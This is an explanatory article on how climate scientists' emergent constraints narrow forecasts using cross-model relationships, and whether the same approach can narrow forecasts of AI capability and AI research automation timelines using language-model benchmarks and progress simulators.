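# Using cross-model relationships to narrow uncertainty in AI capability forecasts

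## What is an emergent constraint, and how does it narrow a forecast?

An emergent constraint is a method for narrowing a forecast when many simulations of the same system give different answers. It comes from climate science, where researchers compare a few dozen simulations of the Earth's climate and look for a feature of today's climate that correlates, across the simulations, with the amount of future change. Then they measure that feature on the real Earth. If simulations in which the feature is strong also change a lot, and the feature is strong on the real Earth, the forecast should move up and the range around it should shrink.

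People who forecast artificial intelligence are in a similar position. Their forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, and when, differ widely, and decisions about safety and regulation must be made before anyone knows which forecasts are right. They also have many AI systems to compare. A relationship that holds across those systems might narrow the range of forecasts, as similar relationships have in some cases for climate. Whether it would depends on what the climate method assumes and how much it narrows forecasts in practice, which is often less than one would expect from a striking scatter plot.

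### Why climate models disagree

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Much of its physics is long established. But nobody can solve the equations exactly for a whole planet, so modelling groups divide the planet into boxes and calculate the temperature, wind and moisture in each, step by step through time. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, a review of the field by Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), puts the atmosphere of a typical recent model at about four million boxes. About 200 of them form a ring around the equator, so each box there is about 200 kilometres wide.

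A thundercloud is a few kilometres wide, too small for a climate model's grid to resolve. But clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, so modellers can't leave them out. Instead, they write a rule, called a parameterization, that estimates the average effect of the clouds in a grid box from conditions such as temperature and humidity. Most small-scale processes have several defensible parameterizations. Research groups have chosen different ones, and their models respond differently to the same amount of greenhouse gas.

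The best-known measure of the disagreement is equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth's surface eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and the climate settles. Settling takes thousands of simulated years, so modellers usually estimate the figure from shorter runs. Williamson's *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* gives a range of 1.84 to 5.68 °C across the latest generation of climate models, wider than in the generations before it.

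The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a narrower range. For decades it put the likely value between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and in 2021, Williamson reports, it changed this to between 2.5 and 4 °C. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements*, a summary of that year's report on the physical science, gives a best estimate of 3 °C, which the panel attributed to better knowledge of climate processes, evidence from past climates and the climate's response to increasing greenhouse forcing. The official range narrowed while the range of the simulations widened. The spread of a set of simulations is one piece of evidence about the future, and it is a mistake to read it directly as the uncertainty.

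Weather forecasters also have to approximate what their grids miss, but they have largely overcome the problem by checking their forecasts against what happens. When they forecast a hurricane, they learn within days which approximations did better. Seven decades of this have made weather forecasts far more skilful. Williamson and colleagues explain that climate forecasters cannot do the same because there is only one Earth, it will go through the coming century once, and people need the forecast now.

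The obvious substitute is to grade climate models on how well they reproduce today's climate, such as present temperature and rainfall, and trust the best performers. Modelling groups do this, and it is a sensible first check, but a model that gets today's rainfall right may still respond wrongly to more carbon dioxide. *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change* notes that the practice has been disparagingly called a "beauty contest", and adds that a model that scores less well may have the better estimate of some key part of future change. Grading models this way doesn't show which present-day features matter for the future. An emergent constraint is an attempt to identify those features by checking which ones correlate with future change across all the climate models.

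### Ensembles

That comparison needs an ensemble, a set of simulations that output the same quantities. How much we should trust the result depends heavily on where the simulations come from.

A multi-model ensemble is a set of different climate models, mostly from different groups. The standard source is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995 and has groups around the world run the same experiments so that others can compare the output. CMIP runs in generations, with CMIP3 supplying simulations for the IPCC's 2007 report, CMIP5 for the 2013 report and CMIP6 for the 2021 report. An ensemble of this kind typically has between 10 and 40 models, which is a small sample by most statistical standards.

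A perturbed-parameter ensemble runs a single climate model many times with different values for the uncertain constants in its parameterizations, such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain. It can have as many members as the computing budget allows, but they all share the same equations, which makes strong correlations easy to find but hard to trust. Researchers using HadCM3, a British climate model, found that the effect of clouds on outgoing heat correlated strongly with climate sensitivity across their perturbed runs. Williamson and colleagues note that this correlation was absent in multi-model ensembles. They have more trust in constraints from multi-model ensembles, where each member is a separate group's best guess at the real Earth.

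Researchers also rerun the same climate model from slightly different starting states. These initial-condition ensembles show how much of the difference between two simulations comes from random climate variability, which helps when the feature of interest is noisy.

### From X to Y

To build an emergent constraint, researchers choose a quantity Y to forecast and a trait X of the present climate. X must differ among the climate models, be measurable on the real Earth, and have some plausible connection with Y. Researchers plot each model as a point, with X on the horizontal axis and Y on the vertical axis. If the points fall near a line, researchers fit that line, which is called the emergent relationship. They then measure the real X and use the line to find the corresponding Y. This estimate, with its error bar, is the emergent constraint.

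The constraint is called "emergent" because each climate model supplies only one point, and the line appears only when researchers compare many models. (The term is unrelated to the "emergent abilities" of AI systems, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly as systems grow.) *Emergent Constraints on Climate-Carbon Cycle Feedbacks* (Cox, 2019) credits Allen and Ingram with coining the term in climate research. The method needs climate models to disagree, which Cox notes is odd, since disagreement is normally treated as a measure of ignorance. If every model had the same X and the same Y, the plot would have one dot and no line to fit.

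The method depends on three conditions. The climate models' X values must span a wide range compared with the error in measuring the real one, or the measurement cannot distinguish between the models. The real value should fall inside that range, because outside it the line is an extrapolation. The real Earth must also lie near the line, even though the line was fitted only to models. This last condition matters most, and it cannot be tested from the plot. Hall and colleagues warn that if every climate model leaves out the same process, the method can neither detect the omission nor correct for it.

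### The snow albedo feedback

The earliest documented emergent constraint, and still the best, is about snow. Snow reflects much more sunlight than the ground or vegetation it covers. When warming melts the snow, the darker surface absorbs more sunlight and warms further. Climate scientists call this the snow albedo feedback, where albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. In *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, Hall and Qu (2006) compared the feedback's strength in 17 CMIP3-generation climate models and found a threefold spread.

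Hall and Qu split the feedback into two factors to find where the spread came from. The first is how much a change in the ground's brightness changes the planet's brightness as seen from space, through air and cloud. In the climate models, a given change at the surface produced a change about half as large at the top of the atmosphere, and most models were within 10% of one another. The second factor is how much the ground darkens for each degree of warming. The threefold spread came from this factor, so they took it as their Y. They computed it as the change in April albedo over land north of 30°N between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries, divided by the change in April temperature.

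Checking that number directly would take about a century of observations. But northern snow also melts every spring, and the land warms and darkens between April and May. X was the same ratio, darkening per degree of warming, for that season. Across the 17 climate models, X accounted for 92% of the variance in Y, a correlation of about 0.96. The slope of the line was close to one, so a climate model whose land darkened by one percentage point per degree in spring also darkened by roughly one percentage point per degree over two centuries. The likely reason is that snow responds quickly and melts in much the same way whether the warmth comes from the season or from greenhouse gases.

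The spring value can be measured by satellite. Hall and Qu combined nearly 20 years of satellite albedo readings with temperature records and compared the result with the simulations. Three climate models came very close to the observed range, eleven had a feedback that was clearly too weak, and three looked too strong. Hall and Qu worried about the satellite data because the readings came from a single visible channel, and converting them into total reflectivity might have introduced an error that is hard to quantify. Still, the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if the satellite estimate of spring darkening were too high by a factor of two.

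The link then held in newer generations of climate models. Across 25 CMIP5 models, the correlation was 0.86 and the slope was 1.11. *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6* (Thackeray, Hall and colleagues, 2021) found the relationship as strong in CMIP6 as before. This is a better record than most, since many other published constraints weakened or disappeared when newer climate models arrived.

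Hall and Qu had hoped that modelling groups would correct the spring feedback in their models and so bring their forecasts together. If they all did, the constraint would disappear. Cox repeats a remark by Hall and colleagues that this happens to emergent constraints once modellers take them seriously. The snow constraint still existed fifteen years after the original paper. Thackeray and colleagues found the spread in X largely unchanged since CMIP5, because a few climate models simulated snow cover or surface albedo so poorly that they hid the improvement in others.

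### The formula

Hall and Qu used the measurement to show which climate models were off. Turning it into a forecast with an error bar takes a little algebra. Write the fitted line as Y = a + bX. Let X_obs be the measured value of X and σ_O the standard deviation of the measurement error. Let σ_f be the typical distance of the climate models from the line, also as a standard deviation. If the errors follow bell curves, then in the form that Williamson and colleagues give,

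estimate of Y = a + b·X_obs

variance of Y = σ_f² + b²·σ_O²

and the uncertainty is the square root of the variance. The first term is there because even a perfect measurement of X leaves the real Earth somewhere in the scatter around the line. The second is there because an error in X becomes an error in Y once it has passed through the slope.

The correlation r determines how large the first term is. Let σ_X and σ_Y be the standard deviations of the two quantities across the ensemble. Ordinary line fitting then gives b = r·σ_Y/σ_X and σ_f² = (1 − r²)·σ_Y². With a perfect measurement, the constraint reduces the uncertainty from σ_Y to √(1 − r²)·σ_Y, so halving it requires a correlation of about 0.87.

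For snow, *A hierarchical statistical framework for emergent constraints* (Bowman, Cressie and colleagues, 2018) uses 25 CMIP5 climate models and a newer satellite measurement of X, which is −0.87 percentage points of albedo per degree, with an error of 0.04. (The sign is negative because albedo falls as the land warms.) The line has a slope of 1.11 and an intercept of 0.05, so the estimate of Y is about −0.92. The two-standard-deviation interval runs from −1.25 to −0.58, compared with roughly −1.5 to −0.3 for the climate models alone, so the constraint removes about half of the uncertainty. It hardly moves the central estimate, because the models' average X was already close to the measured value.

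Satellite measurement error accounts for almost none of the remaining uncertainty. Eliminating it would shrink the interval by only about 4%, because the rest comes from scatter around the line. A seemingly small drop in correlation can therefore widen the interval considerably. With a perfect measurement, 28% of the spread in Y would remain at the correlation of 0.96 in Hall and Qu's original ensemble, compared with 51% at the 0.86 in CMIP5.

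### An invented example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that across an ensemble Y averages 3 with a spread of 0.75, X averages 2 with a spread of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The slope is then 0.8 × 0.75 / 1 = 0.6. Since the line passes through the two averages, the intercept is 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.8.

Now someone measures the real X and gets 3, with an error of 0.3. The estimate of Y is 1.8 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.6. The scatter around the line contributes (1 − 0.64) × 0.75² = 0.2025 to the variance, and the measurement error contributes 0.6² × 0.3² = 0.0324. The total variance is 0.2349, which gives a standard deviation of 0.48. The forecast has narrowed from 3 ± 0.75 to 3.6 ± 0.48, and its center has risen because the measured X was higher than the simulated average.

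With a correlation of 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the slope drops to 0.375 and the forecast becomes 3.4 ± 0.66. The table adds a weaker and a stronger case.

| Correlation between X and Y | Slope b | Scatter around the line | Uncertainty in Y (was 0.75) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 35% |
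| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 58% |

A correlation of 0.5 removes only about an eighth of a forecast's uncertainty, which would change few decisions, even though a correlation that strong is a respectable finding in many fields.

The quality of the measurement matters too, though in this example the error must be large to do serious harm. If the correlation stays at 0.8 but the measurement error grows from 0.3 to 1, as large as the spread of X in the ensemble, the second term of the formula becomes 0.36 and the total variance becomes 0.5625. The uncertainty is then back at 0.75, so the measurement has not narrowed the forecast.

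Bowman and colleagues instead treat the ensemble's spread in X as evidence about the real X and combine it with the measurement, weighting each by its precision. The remaining share of the variance is then 1 − r²/(1 + σ_O²/σ_X²), which can never exceed one. For a measurement error of 0.3 it is 0.48, the same as with the simpler formula. For an error of 1 it is 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the simpler formula. The extra narrowing comes from trusting the climate models about where the real X probably lies, so someone who suspects that they are all off in the same direction has reason not to use it.

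Noise in the simulated X values is a separate problem. If each climate model's X comes from a short run, random variation scatters the points horizontally and flattens the fitted line, so the estimate of Y moves less than it should. Averaging several runs from different starting states reduces this noise.

Both formulas also treat the line as known, but researchers have to estimate it from a few dozen climate models that are partly copies of one another. Statisticians have proposed extra terms for errors in the climate models, which widen the interval.

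### Constraints beyond snow

By 2020, Williamson and colleagues had listed 53 proposed constraints, and climate sensitivity was by far the most common target. Few have a mechanism as simple as melting snow. In many, X and Y are different quantities, and the link between them needs more justification.

A prominent example is the carbon that tropical land, mainly forest, releases as it warms. In an early set of climate models that included the carbon cycle, the estimated loss ranged from 29 to 133 billion tonnes per degree of warming, and the models at the top of the range simulated a catastrophic dieback of the Amazon rainforest. No instrument measures the total carbon stored in tropical land, but there are good records of temperature and of carbon dioxide in the air. Carbon dioxide rises faster in some years than in others, mostly because tropical land takes up less carbon in hot, dry years.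 Cox and colleagues used the strength of this year-to-year response to temperature as X. Across the models, it correlated closely with the long-term loss, and the measured value gave an estimate of 53 ± 17 billion tonnes per degree, which makes the dieback simulations look improbable. A later generation of climate models gave a broadly consistent answer.

The simplest constraints use the present level of a quantity to predict its future level. Some climate models that calculate carbon dioxide from emissions get the 2010 concentration wrong, and those that are too high by then tend to stay too high. Williamson and colleagues report that correcting for this changed a forecast for the end of the century from 980 ± 161 parts per million to 947 ± 35. This narrows the forecast far more than the snow constraint does. The present level predicts the future level well as long as the same process drives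 both, but the relationship weakens later in the century as the feedbacks on which the climate models differ become more important. The method also works only if all the climate models run on the same emissions.

### Terms from AI

Applying the method to AI requires some terms. A language model is an AI system, such as Meta's Llama or Anthropic's Claude, that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and is the usual measure of the size of a training effort. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, such as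 mathematics questions or faults to repair in real software.

Developers often release a model family, a group of language models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size or training compute. Llama 2, for instance, came in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to a number of language models, often from one family, to predict loss or a benchmark score from training compute. The usual form for loss is L = E + A/C^α, where C is compute, E is a floor that loss cannot go below however much compute is used, and A and α are constants that come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion, and forecasters extend the curve to amounts of compute nobody has used yet. Benchmark scores change less smoothly. They start near chance and cannot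 go above 100%, so researchers often fit an S-shaped curve to them.

A scaling law looks much like an emergent relationship because both are lines through a scatter of systems, but their horizontal axes differ. A scaling law uses compute, which developers choose before training starts, while the X of an emergent constraint is a trait that somebody has to observe in the finished system.

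## What would play the part of the climate models in an AI forecast?

A climate model simulates both the Earth's present and its future, so one model can supply both coordinates of a point on the scatter plot. Snowmelt in a simulated spring gives X, and snowmelt over two simulated centuries gives Y. A language model can't supply both coordinates in this way because it contains no simulation of what AI will be able to do in 2030. Language models are what forecasters want to predict, so in the analogy they are closer to the Earth than to the climate models.

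Forecasters can still apply the method to AI in two ways. They can compare language models with one another and use easy measurements of a new model to predict something about it that is harder to measure. Or they can compare progress simulators, which are quantitative models of how AI capability develops over time, and use a measurement of today's AI industry to decide which simulated futures to believe. Comparing progress simulators is much closer to what climate scientists do, but it is far harder than comparing language models and currently fails most of climate scientists' requirements.

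### Comparing language models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected 77 language models from 21 families. Their X is a summary of scores on simple benchmarks, such as tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and short programming exercises. Their Y is a harder capability, such as carrying out a task over many steps as an agent. They fitted a relationship between X and Y across existing language models, then applied it to a language model left out of the fit. In one test, they fitted the relationship using only language models weaker than GPT-3.5 and used it to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

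The new language model plays the part of the real Earth, which makes the problem easier in one respect. New language models come out often, so a forecaster who relies on a faulty cross-model relationship finds out fairly soon, as weather forecasters do when their forecasts are wrong.

An evaluator can use this kind of comparison to predict roughly how a language model will do on an expensive test, once somebody has run the cheap tests on it, but the comparison doesn't produce a date. A forecast for 2028 would need the cheap-test scores of a language model from 2028, which nobody has. The forecaster has to extrapolate them from a scaling law or a trend over time, and any error in the extrapolation shifts the prediction of Y by that error times the slope of the line, exactly as a measurement error would.

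### Comparing progress simulators

A progress simulator is a set of equations with a feedback loop. Researchers use computing power to develop better algorithms, and the resulting AI takes over some of the researchers' work, which speeds up the next round. Each run simulates both 2026 and the 2030s, so it can supply an X from the first and a Y from the second.

The obvious candidate for X is the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which forecasters call uplift. An uplift of 2 means the work goes twice as fast as it would without AI. Y could be the date at which AI can do nearly all of that research. The logic is the same as for snow, since there is one real AI industry with one future, and we can measure its uplift now, at least in principle.

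The best-known simulator of this kind is Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff. Its main inputs are the computing power needed to train an AI that could do every task, the growth of computing power, and the rate at which algorithms improve. Davidson divides AI research into many tasks, which AI takes over as training runs grow. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model's central result is that AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. With Davidson's original settings, general human-level AI arrived in about 2040, but more recent data on computing power and algorithms move that to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A natural X for this model would be the share of tasks that AI can already do.

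GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, models automation the same way and adds AI's effect on the wider economy, which pays for more AI. Its median settings give 2034.

The AI Futures Model comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version estimated that date by extrapolating "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Its median estimate of coding uplift at the start of 2026 was equivalent to having 1.6 times as many engineers. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

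METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a simulator that Thomas Kwa built by simplifying the AI Futures Model. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It sets the uplift in January 2026 between 1.33 and 2, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is in 2032.

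There are about four simulators, plus some earlier versions and back-of-the-envelope models, compared with the 10 to 40 climate models in a typical ensemble. Some of them also build on others. GATE follows Davidson's treatment of automation, and Kwa started from the AI Futures Model. Kwa describes the parameter values as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around", so one group's guess can appear in several simulators. Counting the independent members of such a set is a separate problem, but here there can't be more than a handful.

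The AI forecasting models also produce different kinds of output. One gives a date for automated coding, another gives a date for automated research, and Davidson's headline result is a duration. Climate modellers solved this problem through CMIP, by agreeing to run the same experiments. Someone would have to run a common set of experiments on the AI models before their results could be plotted together.

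### How much would today's uplift say about the date?

METR's simulator is small enough to answer this with some algebra. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI can automate. Kwa assumes that automated tasks never hold anyone up, so people spend all their time on the remaining share, 1 − f, and the uplift is

X = 1/(1 − f)

If AI can do half the tasks, the uplift is 2. If it can do 99%, the uplift is 100.

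The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, where effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. On this curve the odds, f/(1 − f), grow by a constant factor each time effective compute is multiplied by a given amount. Those odds are equal to X − 1. So while effective compute grows exponentially, X − 1 does too. If it doubles every D months, the number of months until the uplift reaches some level X* is

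T = D · log₂[(X* − 1)/(X − 1)]

Kwa has algorithms improving fivefold a year in January 2026 and computing power growing 2.6-fold, which together make effective compute grow 13-fold. The steepness of the S-curve is uncertain, and the range that Kwa allows for it puts D between 4.9 and 13.6 months. The table takes the extremes of both ranges and holds growth constant. (The full simulator also lets automation speed up research and slows the growth of computing power after 2029.)

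| Uplift in January 2026 | Doubling time of X − 1 | Uplift in January 2027 | Years from January 2026 to 99% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 4.9 months | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 1.33 | 13.6 months | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 4.9 months | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 13.6 months | 2.8 | 7.5 |

Two of these runs have the same uplift of 2.8 in January 2027, yet one reaches 99% automation more than four years before the other. Someone who measured uplift perfectly on that day could not tell the two runs apart, because they differ in how fast uplift has been growing.

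With symmetric triangular distributions over the two ranges, the correlation between the uplift in January 2026 and the date of 99% automation is about −0.2. By the formula for emergent constraints, a perfect measurement of that uplift would remove about 2% of the spread in the date. This agrees with METR's own sensitivity analysis, in which the steepness of the S-curve and the diminishing returns to software research move the date most and the other parameters have modest effects. So the growth of uplift looks like a much better X than its level. Measuring growth takes at least two studies that use the same method, and Kwa suggests "multiple uplift studies over time" as one way to pin down the curve.

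In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) replaced time horizon with coding uplift as the preferred anchor for its forecast. It describes a three-parameter version that uses the same formula, in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would then have to double about 4.2 times, which would take about 21 months and put the Automated Coder in spring 2028. But the update cites evidence on present uplift that ranges from 1.04, in a METR study that probably recruited too few AI enthusiasts, to 4, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. With those values, the formula gives waits of 44 months and 13 months.

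Near the present, then, the two groups' simulators reduce to nearly the same equation. If they give the same date, that is mostly evidence that the groups chose similar parameters.

### Many runs of one simulator

The AI Futures Project and METR both run their simulators many times with randomly drawn parameters, a procedure known as Monte Carlo simulation. This can produce any number of points, but they form only a perturbed-parameter ensemble, because every run of a given simulator uses the same equations.

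Correlations found by perturbing one model's parameters may not hold when a different model is perturbed. Williamson and colleagues cite a comparison of two climate models in which some strong correlations in the first model's runs were absent from the second's. The causes of the variation in climate sensitivity also differed between the two models.

In METR's simulator, the correlation of −0.2 follows from Kwa's equations and the range for the S-curve. If Kwa had been certain about the S-curve, the correlation would have been close to −1, and the same measurement of uplift would have seemed to settle the date almost completely, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. The correlation in a Monte Carlo ensemble therefore depends partly on how unsure its author is about everything except X.

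Monte Carlo runs are still useful for testing relationships. If a relationship between uplift and dates appears in runs of the AI Futures Model, researchers can look for it in runs of GATE. A relationship that appears in only one model probably comes from how that model's equations were written.

### What is the uplift now?

Satellites give the springtime darkening of northern land to within about 5%. Estimates of AI's uplift to research range from below 1 to 12.

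| Estimate | Period | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers, randomized trial | early 2025 | about 0.8 |
| The same developers, by their own estimate | early 2025 | about 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff, median of an internal survey | March 2026 | 4 |
| Anthropic researchers, inferred from the amount of code | second quarter of 2026 | about 2.5 |
| Anthropic's overall pace of progress, from all causes | October 2025 to October 2026 | about 2 |
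| The part of that pace due to AI | autumn 2026 | about 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff, informal self-reports | autumn 2026 | about 12 |

Some of this variation is error, though some is real change, because AI improved a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026. In METR's early-2025 trial, which randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. That mistake is a reason for caution about the figures of 4 and 12. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of problems including its sample size, its framing and people's poor calibration on such questions.

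Randomized trials are the obvious remedy because they are the best way to measure X, but they get harder to run as X grows. Kwa (2026) reports that developers now want to use AI so much that METR could not conduct a proper trial.

The rest of the variation comes from definitions. Kwa's own estimate starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps only with coding, total output in a standard economic model of production rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to 2.5, mainly because AI probably helps less with the code that matters most. If AI also needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough estimate from the early-2025 trial, the estimate falls to about 2.

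The uplift of 2.8 applies to researchers' labor. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which AI doesn't supply. Using a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa raises the labor uplift to the power of 0.55, which gives an uplift of 1.8 for research as a whole. This may explain how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress while its staff reported an uplift of 4.

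Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, converts in the other direction, from the overall pace of progress to the speedup in labor. If AI has doubled the overall pace, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, because part of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI has not sped up. If labor and experiments matter about equally, labor must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Sustaining the pace requires an even larger speedup, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra suggests roughly 10 times but calls the figure very uncertain. It is close to what the staff said.

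METR's simulator implies yet another conversion. Labor has such a small weight in it that a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of research would take at least a 4.5-fold uplift to labor, and about 12-fold in the middle of Kwa's ranges. So putting an observed pace of progress on the horizontal axis requires either translating it into labor uplift with a particular simulator's equations or having every simulator output the pace itself. The second option is clearly better because it keeps the disputed conversion out of the measurement.

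The most careful measurement of that pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They found that Anthropic's scores on a capability index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including language models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

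### A constraint on the AI Futures Model

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this measurement to narrow a forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's estimates to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They kept only the AI Futures Model runs that matched this figure in November 2026 and looked at when those runs reached the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The median was February 2027. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029.

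This is very close to an emergent constraint. X is an observable pace, Y is a date, and the relationship between them comes from comparing many simulated histories. Keeping only the runs near the measured X, instead of fitting a line through all of them, is a sensible variation because it doesn't assume the relationship is linear.

An emergent constraint works only if the real value lies well inside the range of the ensemble, and the measured speed-up was in the far tail. A speed-up of 1.7 or more by then had less than a 4% chance even under the group's most aggressive set of parameters. Out of 10,000 runs, fewer than 400 would have been that fast, and those relied on unusual combinations of parameters. In a typical run that fast, AI already matched a median human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, by September 2026.

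A surprise that large has two possible explanations. The real world may be like the rare fast runs, in which case February 2027 is a reasonable estimate, or the simulator may have the mechanism wrong and the surviving runs match the measurement by accident. The filter can't distinguish between these because it assumes the equations are correct. Lifland and colleagues know this, and they use part of their update to look for what the AI Futures Model got wrong. Testing research taste directly would help tell the two explanations apart, since the surviving runs make a definite prediction about it.

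A second filter, which required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November, moved the forecast later. Runs selected only for reaching 1.7 in November tend to be growing even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. As in METR's simulator, the level of uplift is a poor guide without its growth rate.

Besides the filter, Lifland and colleagues used several simpler extrapolations, which put the milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The extrapolations are less independent than they look, since most use either METR's assessment or Anthropic's reports. Still, the case for a large update is stronger than the case for February in particular.

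### The requirements for a usable constraint

Williamson and colleagues want X to span a wide range compared with the measurement error, and they want each member's value of X to be precise. Language models do well on both counts. Their simple benchmark scores cover a wide range, and anyone with access can rerun the benchmarks. Their weakness is that the model people most want to forecast is usually the next and strongest one, which is likely to lie beyond the end of the fitted line. For progress simulators, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, which is wide enough to include both little change and a dramatic acceleration of research.

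Y should also differ between members by more than the uncertainty within each member. A language model's score on a hard benchmark is fairly definite, but a simulator's date is very uncertain. METR notes that a single parameter of the AI Futures Model, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The medians of the different simulators are only a few years apart. If each point on the plot is uncertain by two decades, a line through four of them is very weak evidence of a relationship.

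Williamson and colleagues want the cross-model relationship to rest on a simplified theory with testable assumptions, to take roughly the same form in every member of the ensemble, and to hold in reality too. A new language model is the same kind of system as the older ones, often with similar training, so the last condition is at least plausible, and people can test it on each release. Nobody has been able to test it for progress simulators. Kwa wanted to check METR's simulator on data from before 2026 but thought this probably wasn't feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Climate models share equations for the motion of air and water that physicists have tested for centuries, but the equations that progress simulators share come from the economics of growth and are being applied to a process that has barely begun.

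X must also be an output of the simulation. Climate models routinely meet this requirement, since no modelling group sets the strength of the spring snow feedback directly. But Kwa sets the January 2026 uplift by hand, and in August the AI Futures Project began to use present-day uplift to calibrate its simulator. Measuring uplift more accurately will improve both forecasts, but it isn't an emergent constraint, because the spread in X across the runs reflects only the forecasters' uncertainty about an input. The November filter partly avoided this problem because the August version had produced a prediction of the pace of progress in November.

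Groups could fix some of these faults by agreeing on one definition of uplift, running their simulators on the same assumptions about computing power, and publishing the simulated uplift for each quarter alongside the dates. A few new simulators built on different equations would add more information than another million runs of the existing ones. Even then there would be perhaps half a dozen simulators, too few to establish a relationship by correlation alone, though there are already enough language models to try.

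## How do observational scaling laws predict capabilities across language models?

Training compute is a poor guide to capability when language models come from different developers. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took about 4.6 times as much compute to train as Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores 25%, BLOOM scored 31% and Llama 2 7B scored 44%. Llama 2 7B is 25 times smaller, but it was trained on more than five times as much text.

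A scaling law fitted to a single model family avoids this problem, but most open families have only three to five members, which is very few points for fitting a curve. Ruan and colleagues tried it with two of the larger families, Qwen1.5 and OPT, and each family's scaling law extrapolated accurately on one task and poorly on another.

Observational scaling laws plot performance on a new task against measured capability instead of compute. A single curve can then fit language models from every developer, provided that models with the same capabilities do about equally well on the task, whoever made them.

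### The general capability factor

Observational scaling laws combine two older lines of research. In one, researchers fitted curves of benchmark scores against compute, ignoring who had made each language model. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) reviews this work and credits Owen (2024) with finding that an S-shaped logistic curve predicts scores best.

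Researchers in the other line of work ignored compute and studied how benchmark scores correlate. A language model that does well on school mathematics usually also does well on common-sense puzzles and science questions. Human test scores show the same pattern, which Charles Spearman attributed in 1904 to a general factor, g. The equivalent for language models is the general capability factor, the single dimension that accounts for most of the differences in their scores.

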